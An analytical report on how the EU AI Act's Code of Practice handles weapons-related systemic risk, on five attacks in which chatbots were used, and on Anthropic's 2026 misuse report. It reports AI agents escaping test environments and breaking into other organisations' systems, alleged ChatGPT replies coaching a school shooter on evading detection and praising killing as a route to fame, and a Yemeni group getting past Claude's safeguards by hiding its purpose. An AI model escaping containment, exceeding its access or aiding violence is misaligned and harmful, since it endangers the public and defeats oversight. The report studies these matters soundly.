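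The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office may not have enough people to study the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the drafters had called for 100 in its safety unit.

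The first big dispute is about hacking. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although officially it was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The outcome will also matter for weapons, because companies usually look for dangerous capabilities before release, and the Code expects them to assess risks throughout development.

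### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code of Practice divides the 37 sources into 14 capabilities (things a model can do), 10 propensities (ways it tends to behave), and 13 "affordances" and contextual factors (how a company sets up and releases a model, and the model's surroundings). The Code does not sort the sources by type of harm, so the division between the two right-hand columns is only rough.

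| | Closest to physical harm | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | CBRN and similar weapons; hacking; control of physical systems; use of tools; working autonomously; long-range planning | Infringing fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; learning new tasks; reasoning about itself; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling images, sound and video |
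| Propensities (10) | False or misleading output; unreliable performance; harmful use of capabilities; "lawlessness" | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; discriminatory bias; power-seeking or resistance to changed goals; collusion with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and context (13) | Access to tools and physical systems; release strategy; human oversight; removable safeguards; number of users; balance between offence and defence; vulnerable surroundings; inappropriate use | Scalability; theft or leaks of the model; weak infrastructure security; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI systems |

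Knowledge about weapons is the most obvious of the capabilities, but several others matter because they let a model do more than answer questions. A model that can use tools, plan far ahead and work unsupervised could do parts of a long project that an attacker would otherwise have to do alone. A model that controls robots or industrial equipment could injure someone without anyone acting on what it writes. Hacking can also cause physical harm when the target is a hospital or a power grid.

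Propensities are separate from capabilities because one model may refuse nearly every request for help with violence while another with the same abilities complies. "Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. False output is the source of risk that best fits the bromide case, if the chatbot did recommend the swap. With weapons, a false instruction could reduce harm by making an attack fail or add to it by causing an accident during the preparations. The Code does not address this.

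The third group of sources is the most varied. It includes release strategy, because a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its parameters, the numbers that make it work. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the drafters count weak safeguards of this kind as a separate source. The balance between offence and defence includes how many people might want to misuse the model, how capable they are and how motivated. The number of users and the state of the surroundings are also listed, and they closely match exposure and vulnerability in the scheme that Zanotti and colleagues borrowed from the study of natural disasters.

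Most of the remaining sources concern manipulation, unfair treatment and people losing control of AI systems. The drafters say the whole list is not exhaustive and give no source more weight than another.

### The CBRN risk in two companies

Every company that follows the chapter has to assess four "specified" risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes cases where a model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or significantly increases the damage they could do. These cases can arise at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use.

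The company first writes scenarios of how the risk could arise. It then gathers outside information, tests the model and maps the pathways from model to harm. The tests can include uplift studies. Finally, the company estimates how probable and severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

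The same capability can carry quite different levels of risk. Suppose two companies have models that do equally well on tests of biological knowledge. One gives access only to vetted laboratories, monitors what they do and can cut them off. The other lets anyone download its model, which gives far more potential attackers access, makes the safeguards easier to remove and leaves the company no way to correct a mistake. Either model would also be less dangerous in a country that detects outbreaks quickly and has treatments in stock.

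The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if people can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

But capability becomes central again when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable "tiers" by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also include propensities or risk estimates in the definition. Defining tiers by capability is practical because a company can test a model's knowledge before release, but can mostly only guess how many people will want to misuse it. The drawback is that our two companies could put their models in the same tier, so the difference between them would have to show up in their safeguards and in the written justification that each sends to the AI Office.

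The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate it, and people who get around the safeguards. CSET notes that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they must choose in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch.

### A catalogue and a pathway model

Steimers and Schneider's 2022 taxonomy of risk sources has no separate heading for deliberate misuse. According to the summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025), it divides the sources into ethical matters, such as fairness and privacy, and matters of reliability.

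Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue a much wider range of risk sources in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They compiled the catalogue while experts were drafting the Code, and put it in the public domain so that writers of codes and standards could copy from it. They define a risk source in almost the same way as the Code, and conclude from this definition that risk sources come before harms in the causal chain.

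The catalogue gives more attention than the Code to what can go wrong inside a company. It counts competitive pressure as a risk source because it can lead developers to test safety less thoroughly. It also counts safety measures that do not work as intended. One entry, which appears to have anticipated events in the summer of 2026, describes an AI system that escapes its test environment by exploiting a misconfiguration or a software flaw.

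Under physical impacts, Gipiškis and colleagues mostly list accidents and attacks involving infrastructure, such as a fault in a chemical plant's scheduling software that halts cooling, or a traffic camera that shifts slightly and stops detecting violations correctly. Two entries cover weapons, one on AI systems in general and one on models for drug discovery. The catalogue's 2024 judgement that AI gave attackers no significant help with weapons is out of date for current models.

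Gipiškis and colleagues criticise the MIT repository for mixing causes with effects, and they separate the two in an appendix. Their own main list still includes "damage to critical infrastructure" as a risk source, although it is a harm. The appendix puts CBRN under harms in which the model's output is itself harmful, but instructions for a weapon injure nobody until someone acts on them. They do not claim that the sources are equally likely or severe, and they leave that assessment to the catalogue's users.

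Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, connects risk sources in a sequence from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For CBRN, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is dual use and may never lead to harm, but admits that the line between a hazard and other risk sources is partly subjective. Chin also worked on the Gipiškis catalogue, so the two works are not independent.

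A sequence is useful because it shows where somebody could interrupt it. In Chin's biological example, a developer could limit what a design tool can do, and a government could prepare to contain an outbreak. For the two companies with equally knowledgeable models, the pathways would start from the same hazard and diverge where an attacker gains access.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

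- whether someone intends the harm
- whether the model succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful
- whether humans or AI systems bring the harm about
- whether one agent is involved or several
- whether the causal path is straightforward or has feedback loops
- whether the effects spill over to third parties
- whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

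Chin classifies CBRN risk as an intentional act by humans who use a capable model, with a single agent and a direct, straightforward path to harm. Chin classes the effects as "internalized", meaning that they mostly stay with people directly involved in the activity, which is hard to accept for an attack on strangers. Calling the risk intentional also leaves out accidents, which the Code includes.

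Chin uses the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a historical comparison. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment. The worry is that a future attacker with AI might need less of either. The pathway identifies places to intervene, but Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, so a company can't use it to work out which interventions would save the most lives.

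### Six characteristics and no fixed scale

Under the Code, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to the most advanced capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six "contributing" characteristics also inform the assessment:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only in the most advanced ones.
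- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows with the model's reach.
- **High velocity:** the harm can arrive faster than people can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** one harm can set off others.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** recovery takes extraordinary effort, money or time, or never happens.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

An epidemic that somebody started with a model's help could have all six. The release of a toxic chemical in one building would be fast, and one person could do it, but it would not normally spread or set off further disasters. Irreversibility is less helpful for telling large risks from small ones, because even a single murder is irreversible. Asymmetry matters a great deal for weapons, because if one attacker can kill thousands, it is not very reassuring that nearly all users are harmless.

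The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk should have or how to combine them. Companies have similar freedom in how they express estimates of probability and severity. They can use a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or percentages and euros. Their methods must be at least state of the art, but the Code sets no number of deaths or amount of damage at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

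This makes comparison difficult, because one company's "unlikely" might mean 5 per cent and another's 0.1 per cent, and none of the sample formats includes a period of time. In the drafters' defence, nobody has good data on attacks that have never happened, and a precise percentage could look better founded than it is. Companies must still describe their assumptions to the AI Office. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

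The public will see much less of this, because companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for limiting outside scrutiny.

### What the reporting deadlines rank

Companies also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The time limit depends on what happened.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
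|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, which could be long after the incident. The company must report even if the causal link is indirect or only reasonably likely. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

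Under the Code, severity affects things such as how detailed the report should be and how many people and how much money the company devotes to the incident. The deadlines do not rank harms by severity. If they did, a serious data breach would be worse than a death, and serious damage to property would be as bad as a crippling injury, a ranking hardly anyone would defend.

Urgency is a better explanation for the different reporting deadlines, though the drafters give no reasons. A power grid failure can affect more people every hour, and a stolen model can spread quickly, so a prompt warning may allow others to protect themselves. A death is often a single event that has already ended. It can also take longer to establish a chatbot's role in a death. In the bromide case, the doctors never saw the conversation, even though their patient was alive to answer questions. But this difficulty explains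 only part of the difference, because the reporting period starts only when the company knows or suspects that its model was involved.

Deadlines for bodily harm partly follow severity, since a death must be reported sooner than an injury. That may be the wrong order for preventing harm. If a model is giving thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the first serious injury is as useful a warning as the first death, but the company has five more days to report the injury. Some events, such as a blackout that kills a hospital patient, will belong in more than one row. The safest reading is presumably that the shortest deadline applies.

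Fast reporting depends on companies using the system. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, a leading MEP on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The AI Office could not impose fines until the following month.

### Ordinary explosives and small attacks

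One objection to the Code is that its four specified risks leave out the weapons people use most often, such as conventional explosives, guns, knives and cars. A request to a chatbot for help with a homemade bomb seems to fall outside the scheme.

The Code of Practice specifies four risks as a minimum, and companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must consider include major accidents and illegal, violent or radicalising content. The Code's list of capabilities covers CBRN "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", which a generous reader could take to include explosives.

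Any additional risk must still be systemic. Basic help with a small bomb will usually fail the first condition, that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because older models and ordinary websites may offer the same help. In their own statement, the drafters asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which supports this narrow reading. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the four specified risks, along with threats to fundamental rights, as examples of what these companies must address, and did not mention explosives.

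The case is stronger when many small attacks are considered together. If an advanced agent could guide thousands of inexperienced people through planning an attack, and older models could not, it might meet all three conditions even if each attack killed only one or two people. Reach, one of the six contributing characteristics, seems to fit this scenario. Under the Code, readers should also resolve doubts about its list of risks by interpreting it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. A company could reasonably conclude that bombings belong in its assessment.

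It could also reasonably conclude that they don't, and outsiders might never learn which conclusion it reached. Even a company that includes them has more freedom than it would with CBRN, because it can use other criteria to decide what is acceptable if tiers don't suit a risk outside the four. So the objection is partly right, since the Code allows for ordinary weapons but doesn't guarantee that anyone will assess them.

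The rules on incidents are broader. If a model's involvement led to a death, the company has to report it within ten days, even if the weapon was an ordinary knife rather than a nerve agent. It must then consider such incidents when it lists possible systemic risks.

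## Bombings, poisonings and shootings in which a chatbot was used

Since the start of 2025, police have found chatbot conversations while investigating several bombings, poisonings and shootings. Five of these cases have a fairly detailed public record. The attackers used homemade bombs, drugged drinks and guns, not nerve agents or germs, so the cases mostly involve everyday weapons that the published risk lists disagree about. The death counts below exclude attackers.

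| Case | Date | Deaths | Injuries | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion | 1 January 2025 | 0 | 7 | No trial, because the attacker died |
| Florida State University shooting | 17 April 2025 | 2 | 6 | Criminal trial due in June 2027, civil suits pending |
| Palm Springs clinic bombing | 17 May 2025 | 0 | 4 | No trial, because the attacker and an alleged accomplice died |
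| South Korean drugged drinks | Late 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | 3 | Life sentence, under appeal |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | 10 February 2026 | 8 | 27 | Civil suits pending, one woman charged with conspiracy |

It is fairly easy to show that an attacker used a chatbot but much harder to show that it made a difference, because the attacker may have asked about something he already knew or could have quickly found with a search engine. If the attack would have happened anyway, the chatbot's role does not meet CSET's causal test, but the chatbot could still have made the attack deadlier.

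### Two bombings in the United States

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army special forces soldier parked a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before the vehicle exploded. A week later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said the soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack and had asked it about explosives and ammunition. McMahill knew of no earlier case of this kind in the United States. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

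OpenAI's reply is plausible, especially since a soldier with the attacker's training probably needed less help than most people. But neither the reply nor his military background shows what he did with the answers. To find out, investigators would have to compare the conversation with his training record, his other searches and what he built. If an answer corrected a mistake in his plan, the chatbot helped him, even if the correction was also in a library book.

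In Palm Springs, California, a 25-year-old man died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic. The FBI called the attack terrorism. Federal prosecutors later charged a second man with supplying materials to the bomber. In the same court papers, they cited records from an AI chat application, which they believed showed the bomber asking about explosives. They did not name the application. The second man died in custody within weeks of his arrest, and no court tested the allegations.

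Prosecutors alleged that the bomber had a human partner who shared his views, sent him materials and had stayed at his home. If so, the chatbot's contribution is particularly hard to isolate, because the partner might have given him the same information. The most useful evidence would be a record of what the two men already knew when the bomber began using the chatbot.

### Drugged drinks in South Korea

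In August 2026 a South Korean district court sentenced a 20-year-old woman to life in prison for murdering two men and injuring three others with drugged drinks. She said she had only meant to put the men to sleep so they would not touch her. The court rejected this because her messages showed no sign of an attempted assault, according to Yonhap's *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). The court acquitted her of harming a fourth surviving man.

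The chatbot served mainly as evidence of what she knew. Police first treated the case as aggravated injury. They changed the charge to murder after discovering that she had asked an AI system about the risk of death, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] '강북 모텔 연쇄 살인' 김소영, 무기징역 선고⋯法 "사형은 예외적 형벌*. The judges took her questions to ChatGPT as a sign that she intended to injure the men, and found that she had foreseen and accepted that they might die. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. Both they and the defendant have appealed, according to La Vie Zine's *Prosecutors and convicted killer appeal life sentence in drug-laced drink deaths* (2026).

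This is the only one of the five cases where a court has ruled on what an attacker learned from a chatbot, and the finding is modest. The judges accepted that she might not have known at first that the drinks could kill. They concluded that she later learned this from ChatGPT "and other platforms", so the information was evidently available to her elsewhere. Warnings that too much of a medicine can be fatal are among the most widely available medical information.

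It was probably also the right answer to give. Someone who asks whether a dose is dangerous is usually worried about their own safety or a relative's, and a refusal could leave that person at risk. The case fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, but it is hard to say what a better chatbot would have done with the question on its own. A long series of such questions might have looked different. To show that ChatGPT made the poisonings more deadly, prosecutors would need something like evidence that she changed her method after reading its answers, in a way that matched their content. Yonhap's report of the verdict contains no response from OpenAI.

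### The shooting at Florida State University

Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that the court has postponed the trial of the man accused of the Tallahassee shooting to June 2027. According to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

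The lawsuits make stronger claims. The widow of one of the dead men alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told a federal court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct. Another woman alleges that the chatbot encouraged the shooting. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor from Pennsylvania sued in August 2026. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI for allegedly aiding violent acts.

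OpenAI denies liability. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because American law can hold the maker of a defective product responsible without proof of carelessness.

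None of these arguments settles whether the chatbot helped, because a company can have no legal duty to prevent an attack that its product made easier, and can be careless without affecting the attack. Whether the chatbot helped depends partly on what the gunman could have learned elsewhere. After the shooting, the county sheriff said that the suspect, a deputy's stepson, had taken part in the sheriff's office's training programmes and had access to weapons. Someone with that background may have needed little technical advice. A claim that the chatbot encouraged him would need separate evidence, such as messages in which he hesitated before it replied and grew more determined afterwards.

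### Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian case has the most victims of the five and, since December 2026, the most public evidence about the conversations. The 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

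OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged her conversations about gun violence, and employees discussed telling the police but decided against it. She then opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised for not alerting the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that a specialist team at OpenAI had urged the company to report the account and that its leaders refused.

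Families of the victims, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in San Francisco. An amended complaint, which became public on 8 December, quotes the conversations at length. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes its main allegations. They are that ChatGPT:

- advised the shooter on firearms and on causing more deaths
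- helped her with a technical problem in equipment she is believed to have used
- coached her on avoiding detection after she opened the second account
- wrote fictional accounts of the violence she imagined
- told her that killing would make her famous
- answered a question about the timing of school shootings on the day of the attack.

According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), the lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT treated more than 100 questions about explosives and weapon modifications as routine.

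OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer version, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. It also argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. In the Canadian case, OpenAI invokes users' right to receive information, and Law360 reports that free speech has also become part of the dispute in the Florida litigation.

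The two sides' evidence is compatible. A chatbot could refuse 1,800 requests and still give harmful help with others, and the number of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of requests it answered. Some refusals also matter more than others. If the shooter asked for violent stories 1,800 times and received none, but got one piece of technical advice that worked, the refusal count would look reassuring and the outcome would still be bad. On the other hand, a complaint that selects the worst replies from more than a year of conversations can make a mostly cautious system look reckless. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) points out that OpenAI's defence does not amount to denying that the chatbot produced the content.

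The full logs are not yet public. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations secret, but allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The complete record is still subject to further argument about sealing, according to Bot Mutiny. Experts with access to the full logs could check whether the technical advice was correct, whether the shooter followed it, and whether she had already found it elsewhere.

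NPR reports that the attack on the school began less than three hours after the message. The alleged information about timing probably added very little, because almost anyone who has attended a school knows when it is full. The alleged help with equipment is more likely to have helped her, because it responded to a particular problem she had. But hobbyists discuss gun equipment online, and investigators would have to find out whether she had tried to solve the problem that way first.

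The shooter apparently also had human help. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy, alleging that she exchanged messages with the shooter for months, gave advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. If that is true, the shooter had another source of practical advice and approval, which makes it harder to say that she would have stopped without ChatGPT. Approval from two sources could also have influenced her more than approval from one.

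### A duty to warn and a duty not to help

In its lawsuit, British Columbia asserts that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This claim does not depend on uplift, because even if every answer from ChatGPT was useless, OpenAI had seen enough to ban the account and could have passed on what it knew. A library that lends a chemistry book normally has no comparable information about the reader's plans.

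It is unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. NPR reports that police had visited the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that officers with this history might have recognised the seriousness of a warning from OpenAI. But the earlier visits did not prevent the attack, and another might not have either. How much officers could have done would also depend on what the flagged conversations contained and on Canadian law on seizing weapons.

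A general rule to report users would also have drawbacks. Many people write violent fiction, describe revenge fantasies they'll never act on, or ask about weapons for innocent reasons. If only a tiny share of flagged users are dangerous, police could receive many useless reports, and some troubled people might stop discussing their problems with anyone. Knowing how many accounts were flagged for planning violence, and how many of those users later attacked somebody, would make this trade-off much easier to judge. AI companies are best placed to collect the first figure.

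### Can public information still help an attacker?

AI companies' best factual argument is that an attacker could have found the same information without AI. This argument is strong in these cases because several of the attackers had training or human partners, and the questions that courts and police have described are often about familiar subjects. If a search engine would have given the same answer, removing it from a chatbot may inconvenience ordinary users without saving anyone. Refusals could also lead an attacker to switch to another chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly said she would.

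If an attacker could have switched to another company's chatbot, the first company's chatbot may have added little while chatbots as a group added a lot. OpenAI can reasonably cite the existence of rivals to question its own causal role, but not to show that AI makes no difference to attackers. That would require a comparison with what attackers could do without any chatbot.

Public information can be hard to find, understand and combine, so Bostrom's attention hazard applies here too. People usually claim that chatbots provide information faster, tailor it to the user and encourage the user, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

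| Possible addition | Alternative without AI | Evidence that the chatbot made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A longer search through websites or books | The attacker had a deadline or had already spent a long time without finding the answer |
| Tailoring | A forum, a trained friend or an accomplice | An answer solved a specific problem, and the attacker then changed the plan or weapon |
| Encouragement | Online communities or an accomplice | The attacker was undecided before the replies and became more determined after them |

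Speed seems the least important of the three in the best-documented cases. The conversations in Tumbler Ridge went on for more than a year before the attack, and the South Korean poisonings took place over several months. An attacker with that much time does not need a fast search. Speed could matter more for someone who is briefly angry, because an hour of searching gives them a chance to calm down.

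Unlike a website, a chatbot can ask for more details and tailor its answer to the user. A lawsuit summarised in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment. If the allegation is accurate, the public availability of each fact in the plan would be a weak defence, because nobody had published that plan for her circumstances. The quality of the plan would still matter, since a confident but unworkable plan could make an attack less likely to succeed.

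The argument that the information was already public hardly applies to encouragement, which does not depend on giving someone a new fact. A search engine that lists articles about a famous killer does not praise the reader for wanting to become one. The alleged messages about fame in the Tumbler Ridge case may therefore matter more than the answer about school hours, even though that answer sounds more like operational help. It remains uncertain whether encouragement caused the attack, because a person who asks for approval of a massacre may already have decided to commit one. OpenAI can also point out that the chatbot recommended professional help 500 times, which most websites about weapons would not have done. The same chatbot may have discouraged the shooter on some days and encouraged her on others.

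The evidence that a chatbot made a difference is strongest in Tumbler Ridge, if the quoted replies are accurate and representative. It is weaker in Florida, where the criminal trial has not yet taken place. In South Korea, the court established that the defendant learned of the danger partly from ChatGPT, but the information was easy to find. For the two bombings, the public evidence shows little more than that a chatbot was used.

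### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

Calculating a rate would require at least two numbers, such as the number of attacks in which AI gave significant help and the number of people who used AI during the same period. Neither is known for these attacks. Saying that AI had increased violence would also require an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without it.

Only discovered cases appear in the news. As a hypothetical example, suppose that police look for chatbot records in half of all attacks whose perpetrators used a chatbot, and find them in half of those searches. Five known cases would then imply about 20 in total. If police looked in only one attack in ten, the same five cases would imply about 100. The real share of these attacks in which police look for records probably varies between police forces and changes over time. It may well have risen since the Las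 Vegas case, because investigators now know that chatbot records can be useful. Reported cases could therefore increase even if the number of attackers who use chatbots stayed the same.

Investigators also have unequal access to the evidence. Some phones are locked or destroyed, some users delete their conversations, and a company may hold records that the police or a government can't readily get. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If an attacker used an AI model that runs entirely on their own computer, no company would have records of the conversations.

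As chatbots become more popular, the number of attackers who have used one can also rise even if the number of attacks does not. Suppose that 60 per cent of young adults use a chatbot every week and that chatbots have no effect on violence. If young attackers resembled other young adults, about 60 per cent of them would also be weekly users, and some would ask about their plans, just as other people ask about holidays or homework.

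This makes lists of cases weak evidence that chatbots have made violence worse. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety claims in a report that AI tools are worsening mass shootings and cites the attack at Florida State University, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026). The cases show that safeguards can fail and justify asking companies to improve them, as Everytown does. They can't by themselves show how many shootings AI has caused or how many more people have died because of it.

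These cases are also an unreliable basis for comparing companies. Four of the five attacks involve ChatGPT, and nobody has publicly identified the application used in the Palm Springs attack. ChatGPT's share could mean that it has worse safeguards, but it could also reflect how many people use it, how OpenAI keeps records, or which lawsuits reporters follow. A fair comparison would require knowing how often similar users asked each chatbot for similar help.

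Crime statistics also usually omit people who give up a plan after a chatbot refuses a request, people who follow its recommendation to seek help, and people whose plans fail because its advice was wrong. The published cases are probably more severe than the typical one, because attacks with many victims attract more attention than a poisoning in one household.

People disagree about what to count even when an attack is widely known. One database might count an attack as "AI-assisted" if the attacker asked a chatbot a single factual question, while another might require evidence that the answer affected the outcome. The number of victims can also be unclear. In the South Korean case, Yonhap reports two murders, whereas 김's description of the charges mentions only one death.

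A better study would cover every serious attack in one place over a fixed period and have investigators search every attacker's devices in the same way. It would then compare the attackers' chatbot use with that of similar people who had not attacked anyone. Even this would leave the direction of cause uncertain, because people who have already decided on violence may ask chatbots more questions about it. Controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers decide in advance who gets to use an AI system, but the tests can't reproduce a real attacker's motives.

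## Weapons projects in Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published some of its investigators' findings in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven harm areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (here, training a rival model on Claude's outputs without permission). The chapters on conventional weapons and biology are the most relevant to physical harm.

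The people behind these operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case, which concerns distillation. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse. They show what some users attempted, but not how many people use Claude to work on weapons.

### The missile group in northern Yemen

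In the main weapons case, a group in northern Yemen had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them different jobs, such as researching, writing code and reviewing it.

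Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the ban couldn't stop the group from using it.

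Anthropic did not name the group. El Deeb (2026), in the Associated Press story *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, notes that the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, control northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, replied that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources to develop military capabilities. He said their forces had their own modern production and technology and used all their weapons in self-defence.

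This is an argument that the Houthis did not need Claude, which is slightly different from denying that anyone in their territory used it. It is partly plausible. According to XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 km away and now make many of their systems inside Yemen. If the group did belong to them, a range of 2,000 km would not have been new. But the Houthis still depend on smuggled and imported components, so they might well want guidance software they could develop themselves. Having experienced engineers is also no reason to avoid chatbots, which such engineers elsewhere use every day.

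The failed test is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not say what went wrong and a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software. If the code was at fault, Claude's help was less useful than it appeared, but the code may have been fine.

### Five other weapons cases

Three of the other cases also involved software for weapons, while two were about buying goods and gathering intelligence.

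| User, as Anthropic describes them | Aim | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| China-based, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A system to intercept torpedoes, for the Chinese navy | A draft specification, parts of the software and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Russia-based, probably freelancers | A swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval | Tests in simulation and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
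| China-based defence researcher | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Twelve versions, with a switch partway through the project to a scenario set in Taiwan |
| Russia-based procurement manager | Goods with civilian and military uses, despite European trade controls | Requests to suppliers and at least one order that the user described as shipped |
| China-based defence intelligence writer | Public information on directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

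Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these projects, and it attributes no deaths or injuries to any of them.

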